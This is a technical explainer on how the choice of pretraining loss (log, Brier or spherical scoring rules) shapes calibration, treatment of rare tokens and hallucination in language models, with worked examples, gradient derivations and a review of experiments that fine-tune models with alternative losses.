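# How the pretraining loss function shapes calibration, tail behavior and hallucination in language models

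## What a language model is trained to do, and what calibration and hallucination mean

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a passage, it estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots write their answers by drawing from these estimates one piece at a time. A model learns to make these estimates in pretraining, the first stage of its development, when a neural network is trained to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. A loss function is a formula that assigns a penalty to each prediction, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the average penalty. Nearly all language models are pretrained with the same loss function, cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next.

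Developers have since added many techniques, but prediction remains the core of the method. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the other techniques as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. The choice of loss may therefore affect much of what models do, including how trustworthy their probabilities are, how they handle rare text and how often they invent facts.

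### Tokens and probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens of thousands of entries or more. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word DEEPSEEK, which reaches a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as eight separate letters.

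At each position in a text the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a function known as the softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token *i* and $p_i$ is its probability. Suppose a model has read "The capital of Australia is" and has a vocabulary of only three tokens, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. An exponential is always positive, so every token gets some probability, including the wrong ones.

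The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

If the three tokens of a sentence get probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 in turn, the sentence has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. This decomposition makes the problem manageable, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> texts of twenty tokens, far too many to list, while each prediction involves only 50,000 numbers. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that a model that gets every conditional token probability right also gets the probability of every whole text right.

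To write text, a system draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the passage and repeats. This is called sampling. The model in the example would write Canberra two times in three and Sydney about one time in four. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering the temperature, a constant that divides all the scores before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 raises Canberra's share to 87%.

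### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Cross-entropy, also known as log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. With natural logarithms, the loss for the model above is 0.41 if the next word in the training text is Canberra, 1.41 if it is Sydney and 2.41 if it is Melbourne. A token given a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, and one given a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8. The loss has no upper limit. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the loss on a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

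A training corpus contains many passages, and they do not all continue in the same way. Some people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and write so. Suppose that 70% of the relevant sentences continue with Canberra, 20% with Sydney and 10% with Melbourne. The average loss then depends on how the model's probabilities compare with those shares:

| Model's probabilities (Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne) | Average loss | Excess over the minimum |
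|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.802 | 0 |
| 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 0.808 | 0.006 |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 0.970 | 0.168 |
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 1.099 | 0.297 |

Matching the corpus gives the lowest loss. Even then the loss is not zero, because the text itself is partly unpredictable; the remaining 0.802 is the entropy of the data, and no model can get below it on average. The excess in the last column is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the expected extra log loss from using one distribution to predict data drawn from another. Writing *q* for the distribution of the data and *p* for the model's, the average loss splits into two terms:

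$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_i q_i \log q_i}_{\text{entropy of the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the model, so training can lower only the second. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore amounts to minimizing the KL divergence from the data to the model. Exchanging the two distributions generally changes the divergence. For the overconfident model in the third row, it is 0.168 from the data to the model and 0.121 from the model to the data.

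Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. The minimum in the example corresponds to a perplexity of 2.2, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice between two tokens.

### Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

Statisticians were studying losses of this kind long before language models existed, often with weather forecasts in mind. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a predicted probability distribution against the outcome that occurred. Let $S(p,i)$ be the score for forecast *p* when outcome *i* occurs, with higher scores being better, and let $S(p,q)=\sum_i q_i\,S(p,i)$ be the average score when outcomes really follow the distribution *q*. The rule is strictly proper if

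$$S(q,q) \ge S(p,q) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q, \text{ with equality only when } p = q.$$

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back at least to a 1952 paper by Good, and the term "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

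Many natural-looking rules fail the test. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome. In the Australian example, an honest forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% would then score 0.54 on average (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). Putting 100% on Canberra would score 0.70 on average, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Using the logarithm of the probability as the score removes this incentive, because a forecaster who put 100% on Canberra would score minus infinity whenever she was wrong.

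The log score, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, is strictly proper. So are the Brier score and the spherical score, which depend on the whole predicted distribution. The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the predicted probability of the observed outcome. Apart from trivial variants, it is the only proper rule that is local.

Under any strictly proper rule, a forecast's shortfall is the gap between $S(q,q)$ and $S(p,q)$. For the log score, this gap is the KL divergence. The best forecast is the same under every such rule, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalize a given mistake. These differences matter only when a model can't match the data perfectly. Real models never can, because their parameters and training data are limited, so the loss influences which mistakes they make.

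### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the standard example, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), a forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30% happen in the long run, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is a property of a large set of forecasts and their outcomes, so a single forecast cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

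Calibration is also a weaker property than it sounds. Experienced weather forecasters are on the whole well calibrated, according to work by Murphy and Winkler cited in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, but so is a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day. In a town where it rains on 30 of every 100 days, one forecaster might always say 30%. Another might say 60% on 40 of the days and 10% on the other 60, with rain on 24 of the first group and 6 of the second. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second forecaster helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call the concentration of forecasts sharpness, and recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Strictly proper scores such as log loss reward both qualities. The second forecaster's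 average log loss is 0.46, lower than the first's 0.61.

To check calibration in practice, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, for example all those between 70% and 80%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. A plot of accuracy against confidence is a reliability diagram. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

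$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin *m*, *n* is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. If a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 20 right (50%), its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that ECE depends on how many bins the researcher chooses, and that a uniformly confident model can get a deceptively low ECE on easy questions.

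A strictly proper loss does not guarantee calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared two image classifiers on the same set of pictures. The average confidence of a small network designed in 1998 closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network from 2016 was more accurate but substantially overconfident. Their explanation is that a large network can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence after it classifies almost all its training images correctly. The true probabilities minimize a strictly proper loss in expectation over the true distribution, but a network that has memorized its training examples can have a low loss on them without giving good probabilities for new ones.

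The same language model can be calibrated about one kind of event and not about another, so we also have to choose which kind to measure. On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single token (A, B, C or D), and its probability serves directly as the confidence. Open-ended questions are harder because the probability of one answer is spread over many strings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence with the same meaning. They sample repeatedly, group the responses by meaning and use the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence.

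### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. Researchers usually distinguish two kinds, though they draw the line in different places. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the material in the prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that summarizes an article on the approval of the first Ebola vaccine and writes that the regulator rejected it. An extrinsic hallucination is a false claim about the world that the prompt neither supports nor refutes. The same paper's example is a claim that the "Parisian Tiger", an invented animal, was hunted to extinction in 1885. Most theories about the loss function are meant to explain extrinsic hallucinations, and from here on "hallucination" alone refers to this kind.

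Researchers still disagree about how to define hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, defines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data and distinguishes it from factual error. By that definition, a model whose information is out of date is not hallucinating. The two definitions largely coincide in the theoretical work because Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contains no false statements, so a factual error can have no basis in the data. Real corpora do contain false statements. A model that matched the Australian sentences above perfectly would be perfectly calibrated as a predictor of that text, but it would name the wrong capital three times in ten.

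Sampling also produces false statements when a model has no good information. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. The three different answers suggest that the model's probability was spread thinly over the calendar, so any single date sampled from it was very likely to be wrong. Lowering the temperature would make the answers more consistent but not much more likely to be true. The model could instead have abstained by answering "I don't know".

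### Base models and the two parts of the question

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues text in the style of its corpus and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, which is further training on demonstrations, human preferences or rewards for good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, lists solving science problems, writing code and being honest among the things models learn from reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. The pretraining loss measures only the base model. DeepSeek-V3 had been through both stages when it gave the three birthdays, so its behavior alone cannot show what cross-entropy does.

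Even for base models, "the effect of the loss" can mean two things. Some behavior may come from cross-entropy in particular, either from its locality or from its unlimited penalty when an event the model considered nearly impossible occurs. Other behavior may come from rewarding honest prediction, which every strictly proper loss does, so a model trained to the same standard with the Brier or spherical score would show it too. A developer might be able to fix a fault of the first kind by changing the loss, but switching to another strictly proper loss would not fix a fault of the second kind.

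## One next-token prediction scored by the log, Brier and spherical rules

The log, Brier and spherical rules are all strictly proper, so they differ only in how they score a model whose predicted distribution does not match the true one. A single next-token prediction can show how.

### The three formulas

Suppose that a model gives probability $p_j$ to each token *j* in its vocabulary, and that token *i* occurs. With higher scores being better, the three rules are

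$$S_{\text{log}} = \log p_i \qquad S_{\text{Brier}} = 2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2 \qquad S_{\text{spherical}} = \frac{p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}}$$

The square root in the last formula is the length of the probability vector, written $|p|$. The length is 1 if the model puts everything on a single token, and it shrinks as the model spreads its probability more widely. The log score ranges from minus infinity to 0, the Brier score from −1 to 1 and the spherical score from 0 to 1. The model that gave 66.5% to Canberra, 24.5% to Sydney and 9.0% to Melbourne would get these scores:

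| Token that occurs | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | −0.41 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Sydney | −1.41 | −0.02 | 0.34 |
| Melbourne | −2.41 | −0.33 | 0.13 |

The sum of squares removes the incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster who moves more probability to the likeliest token usually raises $p_i$, but she also increases the sum of squares, and this increase lowers her score whichever token occurs.

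*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the Brier score for weather forecasting. Brier wanted a score that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not improve by stating probabilities they did not believe. His original formula codes the category that occurred as 1 and the others as 0, then sums the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities. The score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one, and subtracting it from 1 gives the formula above. In his example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster's average score was 0.19. It rained 30% of the time, and forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42.

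Good proposed the log score two years later, in 1952. Roby (1964) used the spherical score in an experiment for the US Air Force, described in *Belief States*, though later authors usually cite a 1965 publication of his for it. He asked 24 students to estimate the proportion of blue chips in an urn by distributing 12 betting points over four possible answers. Each student's score was the number of points on the correct answer divided by the length of the vector of all four bets. A student who bet 6, 3, 2 and 1 points had a vector of length √50, or 7.07, and would score 0.85, 0.42, 0.28 or 0.14, depending on which answer was right.

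The Brier and spherical scores each belong to a larger family of strictly proper rules. Shao and colleagues give the two families, the power scores and the pseudo-spherical scores, as

$$S_{\text{power}} = \alpha p_i^{\alpha-1} - (\alpha-1)\sum_j p_j^{\alpha} \qquad S_{\text{pseudo}} = \frac{p_i^{\alpha-1}}{\bigl(\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}\bigr)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}}$$

for any α greater than 1. Setting α to 2 gives the Brier and spherical scores. As α approaches 1, both families approach the log score, once we subtract 1 from the score and divide by α − 1. A developer could therefore choose a rule anywhere between log and Brier, or between log and spherical.

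All three rules are strictly proper for the same geometric reason. Gneiting and Raftery show that any strictly proper rule corresponds to a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) function *G*, whose value at *q* is the expected score of a forecaster who reports the true distribution *q*. For the Brier score, *G* is the sum of squared probabilities; for the spherical score, it is the length of the probability vector; and for the log score, it is minus the entropy. If the forecaster reports *p* instead, the expected score is the height at *q* of the plane that touches the bowl at *p*. The bowl lies above that plane everywhere except at the point of contact, so any report other than *q* lowers the expected score. The size of the drop depends on how sharply the bowl curves between *p* and *q*, which differs among the three rules.

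### Why only the log score is local

Two models each give the observed token a probability of 0.5. The first puts the remaining 0.5 on a single wrong token, and the second spreads it over 50 tokens at 0.01 each. Both have a log score of −0.693. The Brier score (higher is better here) is 0.5 for the first model and 0.745 for the second, and the spherical score is 0.707 for the first and 0.990 for the second. The Brier and spherical rules are non-local and penalize concentrating probability on one wrong token, while the log score depends only on the probability of the observed token.

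No other choice of formula would combine this indifference with propriety. According to a theorem usually credited to Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, every proper local rule has the form

$$S(p,i) = A \log p_i + B(i)$$

with *A* positive, provided that there are at least three possible outcomes. The term $B(i)$ depends only on which token occurs, so the forecaster can't influence it, and *A* only changes the units. These are the "trivial variants" of the log score.

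A short argument shows why, at least for smooth scores. Suppose the score is some function $f_i(p_i)$ of the observed token's probability alone. The expected score is then $\sum_i q_i f_i(p_i)$, where *q* is the true distribution. If the rule is proper, an honest forecaster cannot gain by moving a tiny amount of probability from token *j* to token *k*. The gain on one token must therefore exactly cancel the loss on the other:

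$$q_j f_j'(q_j) = q_k f_k'(q_k)$$

This must hold for every possible *q*. With three or more tokens, we can keep $q_j$ fixed and change $q_k$ by moving probability between token *k* and a third token. The left side doesn't change, so the right side must equal some constant *A* for every value of $q_k$. Then $f_k'(q_k) = A/q_k$, and integrating gives $f_k(q_k) = A \log q_k$ plus a constant.

With only two outcomes, fixing one probability fixes the other, so many functions satisfy the equation. The Brier score is then local too, because $p_i$ determines the whole forecast. A language model always has thousands of possible next tokens, so this exception doesn't apply to next-token prediction, but it matters for experiments on yes/no questions.

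Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved a version of the theorem in 1966, earlier than it is usually dated. Their proof assumed differentiable scores, but McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that the assumption is unnecessary.

More rules count as local under looser definitions. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2011) also allows the score to depend on the probabilities of designated neighbors of the outcome. If the outcome is a count, 3 and 5 are natural neighbors of 4, but a vocabulary of tokens has no such obvious structure. Some of these rules have an advantage over the log score because they can be computed from probabilities known only up to a constant factor. The log score uses only the probability of the token that occurred, but the softmax computes that probability by dividing by a total over the whole vocabulary, so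 the score still depends on the network's raw scores for every token.

### Arguments for and against the log score

Because the log rule is local, a forecaster who gave the truth a higher probability always gets a higher score. Under the other two rules, that forecaster can score lower. Suppose one model gives the observed token 0.5 and one other token 0.5, while a second model gives the observed token 0.35 and spreads the rest evenly over 50 other tokens. The second model scores higher under both the Brier rule (0.569 against 0.5) and the spherical rule (0.967 against 0.707). Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that students would probably find such a result unfair in an exam.

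He also gives a more theoretical reason for preferring the log score. In Bayesian statistics, the evidence for one forecaster over another is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. The difference between their log scores is the logarithm of this ratio, and no other rule is consistent with this way of weighing evidence. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, adds that the log score can be read directly in bits of information. With base-2 logarithms, a forecaster who leads by one point gave the outcome twice the probability that the other did.

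In practice the rules often produce similar rankings. Bickel analyzed five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers for each of 15 questions. The correlation between students' overall ranks under the log and Brier rules was 0.991, though on single questions it fell as low as 0.906. In his simulations, the agreement was perfect with two possible answers and declined steadily as he increased the number to eight. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows far more disagreement, but averaging over many predictions reduces it, as it did in the exam.

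The main case against the log score comes from Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*. Selten wanted to compare theories that predict the results of experiments. His first objection was that the log score is too sensitive to small probabilities. If a theory gives zero probability to something that happens even once, it scores minus infinity, however well it predicts everything else. When a probability is just above zero, a tiny change in it can still change the score a lot.

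Selten's second objection was that the log score is not symmetric. He argued that if one of two theories is true, the expected penalty for believing the other should be the same whichever is true. Under the log score, that penalty is the KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two theories. Suppose one theory gives an event a probability of 0.001 and the other gives it 0.000001. The expected penalty for believing the wrong theory is about 0.0059 if the first is true and about 0.0010 if the second is. Selten proved that the Brier score, apart from changes of scale, is the only rule that satisfies his four axioms, which include this symmetry.

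These objections are weaker for language models than for theories about experiments. A softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty is never infinite, and the target is always the distribution of the data. But the log loss is still sensitive to very small probabilities. Training corpora contain typing errors and garbled characters that nobody could predict, and one token with a probability of one in a million adds about as much to the loss as twenty tokens with a probability of one half.

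### How much a mistake on a rare token costs

Suppose that a token has a true probability of 0.001 and the model gives it 0.000001, moving the difference to a token with a true probability of 0.999. The model now underestimates the rare token a thousandfold. For comparison, suppose that in another context two tokens are equally likely and the model gives them 0.45 and 0.55. The expected losses in excess of the minimum are:

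| Mistake | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token: 0.000001 instead of 0.001 | 0.0059 | 0.0000020 | 0.0000005 |
| Common token: 0.45 instead of 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0035 |

The log score penalizes the two mistakes about equally. The Brier score penalizes the mistake on the common token 2,500 times as much as the one on the rare token, and the spherical score penalizes it 7,000 times as much. If the two contexts are equally frequent and a network has the capacity to correct only one mistake, correcting the one on the rare token lowers the log loss slightly more, but correcting the one on the common token lowers the Brier and spherical losses far more.

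The general pattern follows from the formulas. Let $\delta_j = p_j - q_j$ be the error on token *j*. The excess loss is

$$\text{Brier: } \sum_j \delta_j^2 \qquad\qquad \text{log: } \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{\delta_j^2}{q_j}$$

where the approximation for the log loss holds when the errors are small relative to the true probabilities. The Brier loss counts an error of a given size equally on any token. The log loss divides the squared error by the token's true probability, so the same error counts for more on a rarer token.

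Under the non-local rules, a model can ignore the whole tail and lose little expected score. Shao and colleagues consider a vocabulary of 100 tokens in which one token has a probability of 0.901 and each of the other 99 has 0.001. A model that puts 100% on the first token ignores almost a tenth of the total probability. Its expected Brier score is 0.8020, compared with a best possible 0.8119, and its expected spherical score is 0.9010, compared with a best possible 0.9011. Its expected log score is minus infinity.

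For two outcomes, Gneiting and Raftery use work by Schervish to connect these weights to practical decisions. Different people act on a forecast when the probability exceeds different thresholds *c*. One person takes an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 30%, and another evacuates a town if the chance of a flood is above 0.1%. Every proper score is a weighted average of the losses such people suffer from bad forecasts, and the rules differ in how they weight the thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights each by $1/(c(1-c))$. Under the log score, a threshold of 0.1% therefore counts about 250 times as much as one of 50%.

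These weights can affect what a model learns even on yes/no questions. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one language model to forecast news events under five strictly proper rules. The calibration error ranged from 0.043 with the log score to 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight near 50%.

The rules also differ in whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. Suppose the true probabilities of two outcomes are 80% and 20%, and compare a forecast of 90% and 10% with one of 70% and 30%. Both are off by ten points, and the Brier score penalizes them equally. The log score penalizes the overconfident forecast more, with an excess loss of 0.044 compared with 0.026 for the underconfident one. The spherical score penalizes the underconfident forecast more, with an excess loss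 of 0.0105 compared with 0.0074. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that the log and spherical scores also give opposite rankings for a class of continuous forecasts with equal and opposite errors, where the spherical score favors the more concentrated forecast.

### What the network learns from one token

The choice of rule affects how training proceeds, as well as where ideal training would lead the model. A network learns by gradient descent, which calculates how much a small change in each parameter would improve the score $S$ and moves the parameters accordingly. The parameters affect $S$ only through the raw scores *z* that enter the softmax, so a useful measure of the learning signal is the gradient of $S$ with respect to $z_i$, the raw score of the token that occurred.

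Raising $z_i$ takes probability from every other token in proportion to what it has. The derivatives of the softmax are

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1-p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_i} = -p_i p_j \quad (j \ne i)$$

For the log score, dividing the first derivative by $p_i$ gives the gradient immediately:

$$\frac{\partial S_{\text{log}}}{\partial z_i} = 1 - p_i$$

For the other two rules we also need the derivative of the sum of squares. Adding up the contributions of all tokens gives $2p_i(p_i - |p|^2)$. Subtracting this from the derivative of $2p_i$ gives the Brier gradient:

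$$\frac{\partial S_{\text{Brier}}}{\partial z_i} = 2p_i(1-p_i) - 2p_i(p_i - |p|^2) = 2p_i\bigl(1 - 2p_i + |p|^2\bigr)$$

The spherical score is a quotient, so it is easier to differentiate its logarithm, $\log p_i - \frac{1}{2}\log |p|^2$, and then multiply by the score itself:

$$\frac{\partial S_{\text{spherical}}}{\partial z_i} = S\left[(1-p_i) - \frac{p_i(p_i-|p|^2)}{|p|^2}\right] = S\left(1 - \frac{p_i^2}{|p|^2}\right)$$

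The log gradient has no factor of $p_i$ in front, because the logarithm's steep slope near zero cancels the softmax's flat one. The other two gradients keep the factor, so they vanish as $p_i$ approaches zero. Some examples show the consequences:

| Model's probabilities | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 50,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.00004 | 0.0045 |
| 0.001 on the observed token, 0.999 on one rival | 0.999 | 0.0040 | 0.0010 |
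| 0.5 on the observed token, 0.5 on one rival | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.354 |
| 0.5 on the observed token, the rest over 50 tokens | 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.019 |

The first row approximates a network at the start of training. The log gradient there is about 25,000 times the Brier gradient and 220 times the spherical one. In the second row, the model is confidently wrong, and only the log score produces a strong correction. In the last row, the spherical score is close to its maximum because the observed token is far more probable than any other single token, even though the other tokens together have half the probability.

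The differences in overall size matter less than they appear to in the first row. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a related optimizer, which divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 would therefore leave the updates almost unchanged. This division would also largely compensate for gradients that are uniformly small at the start.

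Adam cannot restore the balance between tokens, however, because the training procedure averages their gradients before Adam rescales the result. In a batch that contains the examples in the second and third rows, the token with a probability of 0.001 has twice the influence of the token with a probability of 0.5 under the log score. It has less than a hundredth of the other token's influence under the Brier score and about 1/350 under the spherical score.

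Rare tokens are at the same disadvantage when we average over every token that might come next. The average log gradient on the raw score of token *k* is $q_k - p_k$, the gap between the true and predicted probabilities. For the rare token in the previous section, which has a true probability of 0.001 but a predicted probability of 0.000001, this is about 0.001. The average Brier gradient on the same token is about 0.000000004. With unlimited capacity, data and time, a model trained with the Brier score would eventually correct this mistake, but in any real training run it would correct almost everything else first.

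### From one token to a whole text

The log score has another practical advantage when the outcome is a whole text, because it requires only the probability that the model gave to that text. The Brier and spherical scores also require the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible texts, and there are far too many to list.

Sampling could in principle get around this, because the sum of squares equals the average probability that a model gives to texts it has generated, but it would not provide a usable training signal. If a model's loss averages 2 per token, a typical text of twenty tokens has a probability of about $e^{-40}$, or 4 × 10<sup>−18</sup>. Both terms of the Brier score would be tiny, and so would the gradient.

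Shao and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each token separately and adding up the results:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} S\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x_{<t}),\, x_t\bigr)$$

Each prediction now has only as many outcomes as the vocabulary has tokens. The softmax already calculates all their probabilities, so squaring and adding them takes little extra computation. The combined loss is still strictly proper, because its expected value is lowest only when every conditional prediction is right, which makes the probability of every text right too. Shao and colleagues used this method to train translation and summarization models with the Brier and spherical scores.

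Scoring tokens separately gives the same loss as scoring the whole text under the log score, but under the other rules it gives a different loss that depends on how the tokenizer divides words. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.18 and the model always puts the remaining probability on a single rival. If the word is one token, its Brier loss (its shortfall from the perfect score of 1) is 1.34. If the tokenizer splits it into three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the losses are 0.50, 0.72 and 0.02, for a total of 1.24. The log loss is 1.71 in both cases. Two developers who train on the same corpus with different tokenizers would therefore be using the same loss if they chose cross-entropy, but slightly different losses if they chose the Brier or spherical score.

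## Language models trained with Brier and spherical losses

Given the gradients above, a network trained from scratch with the Brier or spherical score would probably learn slowly and neglect rare tokens. Few researchers have tried it. Shao and colleagues ran the main test, scoring each token separately and comparing the logarithmic, Brier and spherical losses on translation and summarization. Several less direct trials have followed, but nobody appears to have pretrained a large next-token model with either the Brier or the spherical score.

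### Training from scratch

Shao and colleagues trained Transformers with the log, Brier and spherical scores on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, 35.8 million English–French pairs, and 311,000 news articles with summaries. They measured the translations by BLEU, which compares short word sequences in the output with those in a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, and the summaries by ROUGE, a similar measure of overlap. On all three datasets, the models trained with the log score improved fastest and ended with the best results. The spherical score came second and the Brier score last.

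The three losses have the same optimum, so the gap must arise during training. Shao and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that the log score has a larger gradient at the start. The other is that they took training settings, such as the learning rate, from earlier work that used the log score and did not retune them for the other two losses.

The smaller gradients at the start of training may matter little, because optimizers such as Adam largely compensate for them. The imbalance between probable and improbable tokens may matter more, because Adam cannot correct it. We would need a run tuned for the Brier score to tell how much of the gap better settings would close.

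### Changing the loss partway

The results were different when the models had first learned with the log score. Shao and colleagues took an earlier checkpoint of each log-trained model and trained it for the remaining steps with one of the other losses. For English–German, these were the last 50,000 of 200,000 steps. They also tried the losses on LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which Meta had pretrained with cross-entropy. They changed the loss only during post-training, when they tuned the models on 52,000 demonstrations of how to follow instructions.

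| Task and model | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, Transformer (BLEU) | 27.61 | 28.01 | 28.07 |
| English–French, Transformer (BLEU) | 41.92 | 42.50 | 42.09 |
| News summaries, Transformer (ROUGE-1) | 39.72 | 40.20 | 40.20 |
| English–German, LLaMA-7B (BLEU) | 25.42 | 29.15 | 29.07 |
| Average of four translation tasks, LLaMA-7B (BLEU) | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| Average of four translation tasks, LLaMA-13B (BLEU) | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
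| News summaries, LLaMA-7B (ROUGE-1) | 28.66 | 32.15 | 30.89 |

Both alternatives improved the results in every row. The gains were small for the Transformers and large for LLaMA-7B, which translated about as well after Brier tuning as LLaMA-13B did after log tuning. The average gain for LLaMA-13B was about half that for LLaMA-7B. On open-ended questions, the models tuned with the Brier and spherical scores did better overall than the log-tuned model, especially at reasoning and extracting information, but the log-tuned model was better at writing, role-play and science questions.

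As Shao and colleagues fine-tuned the English–German model, its translations became more like the human ones, which raised BLEU, but it gave the human translations less probability, which lowered its log score significantly. The gains in translation quality therefore do not mean that the models had become better predictors. Shao and colleagues conclude that improving one score can worsen another on the way to the optimum they share, and that researchers should evaluate language models with several scores instead of perplexity alone.

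The way Shao and colleagues generated translations probably explains part of the contradiction. They used beam search, which keeps a few candidate texts at each step (five for English–German) and looks for the one with the highest total log probability, usually adjusted for length. Unlike sampling, beam search almost never outputs an improbable continuation. A model can therefore lose accuracy in its tail without much effect on BLEU, as long as its most probable translations improve.

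A comparison in the same paper also suggests that some of the gain came from concentrating probability on the most likely words. Shao and colleagues tested a loss from their earlier work that is not proper and is designed to make the model's distribution sharper than that of the data. It raised English–German BLEU to 27.80, about half the gain from the Brier score, and the ROUGE-1 score for summaries to 40.15, almost the same as with the Brier score.

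They measured neither calibration nor hallucination. The drop in the log score can't replace a measurement of calibration, because a few very small probabilities on tokens that occurred could have caused it. A higher BLEU score is also weak evidence about invented facts, since a translation can share most of its words with the reference and still get a name or number wrong.

### Score smoothing

One part of the study does test how the losses treat improbable tokens. Developers often use label smoothing, a technique that discourages overconfidence by training a model toward a flattened version of the data. With a smoothing factor ε and a vocabulary of *m* tokens, the target becomes

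$$q_i^{\epsilon} = (1-\epsilon)\,q_i + \frac{\epsilon}{m}$$

If ε is 0.1 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, every token has a target probability of at least 0.0003%, even if it never occurs in that context. A token that always occurs there has a target probability of just over 90%.

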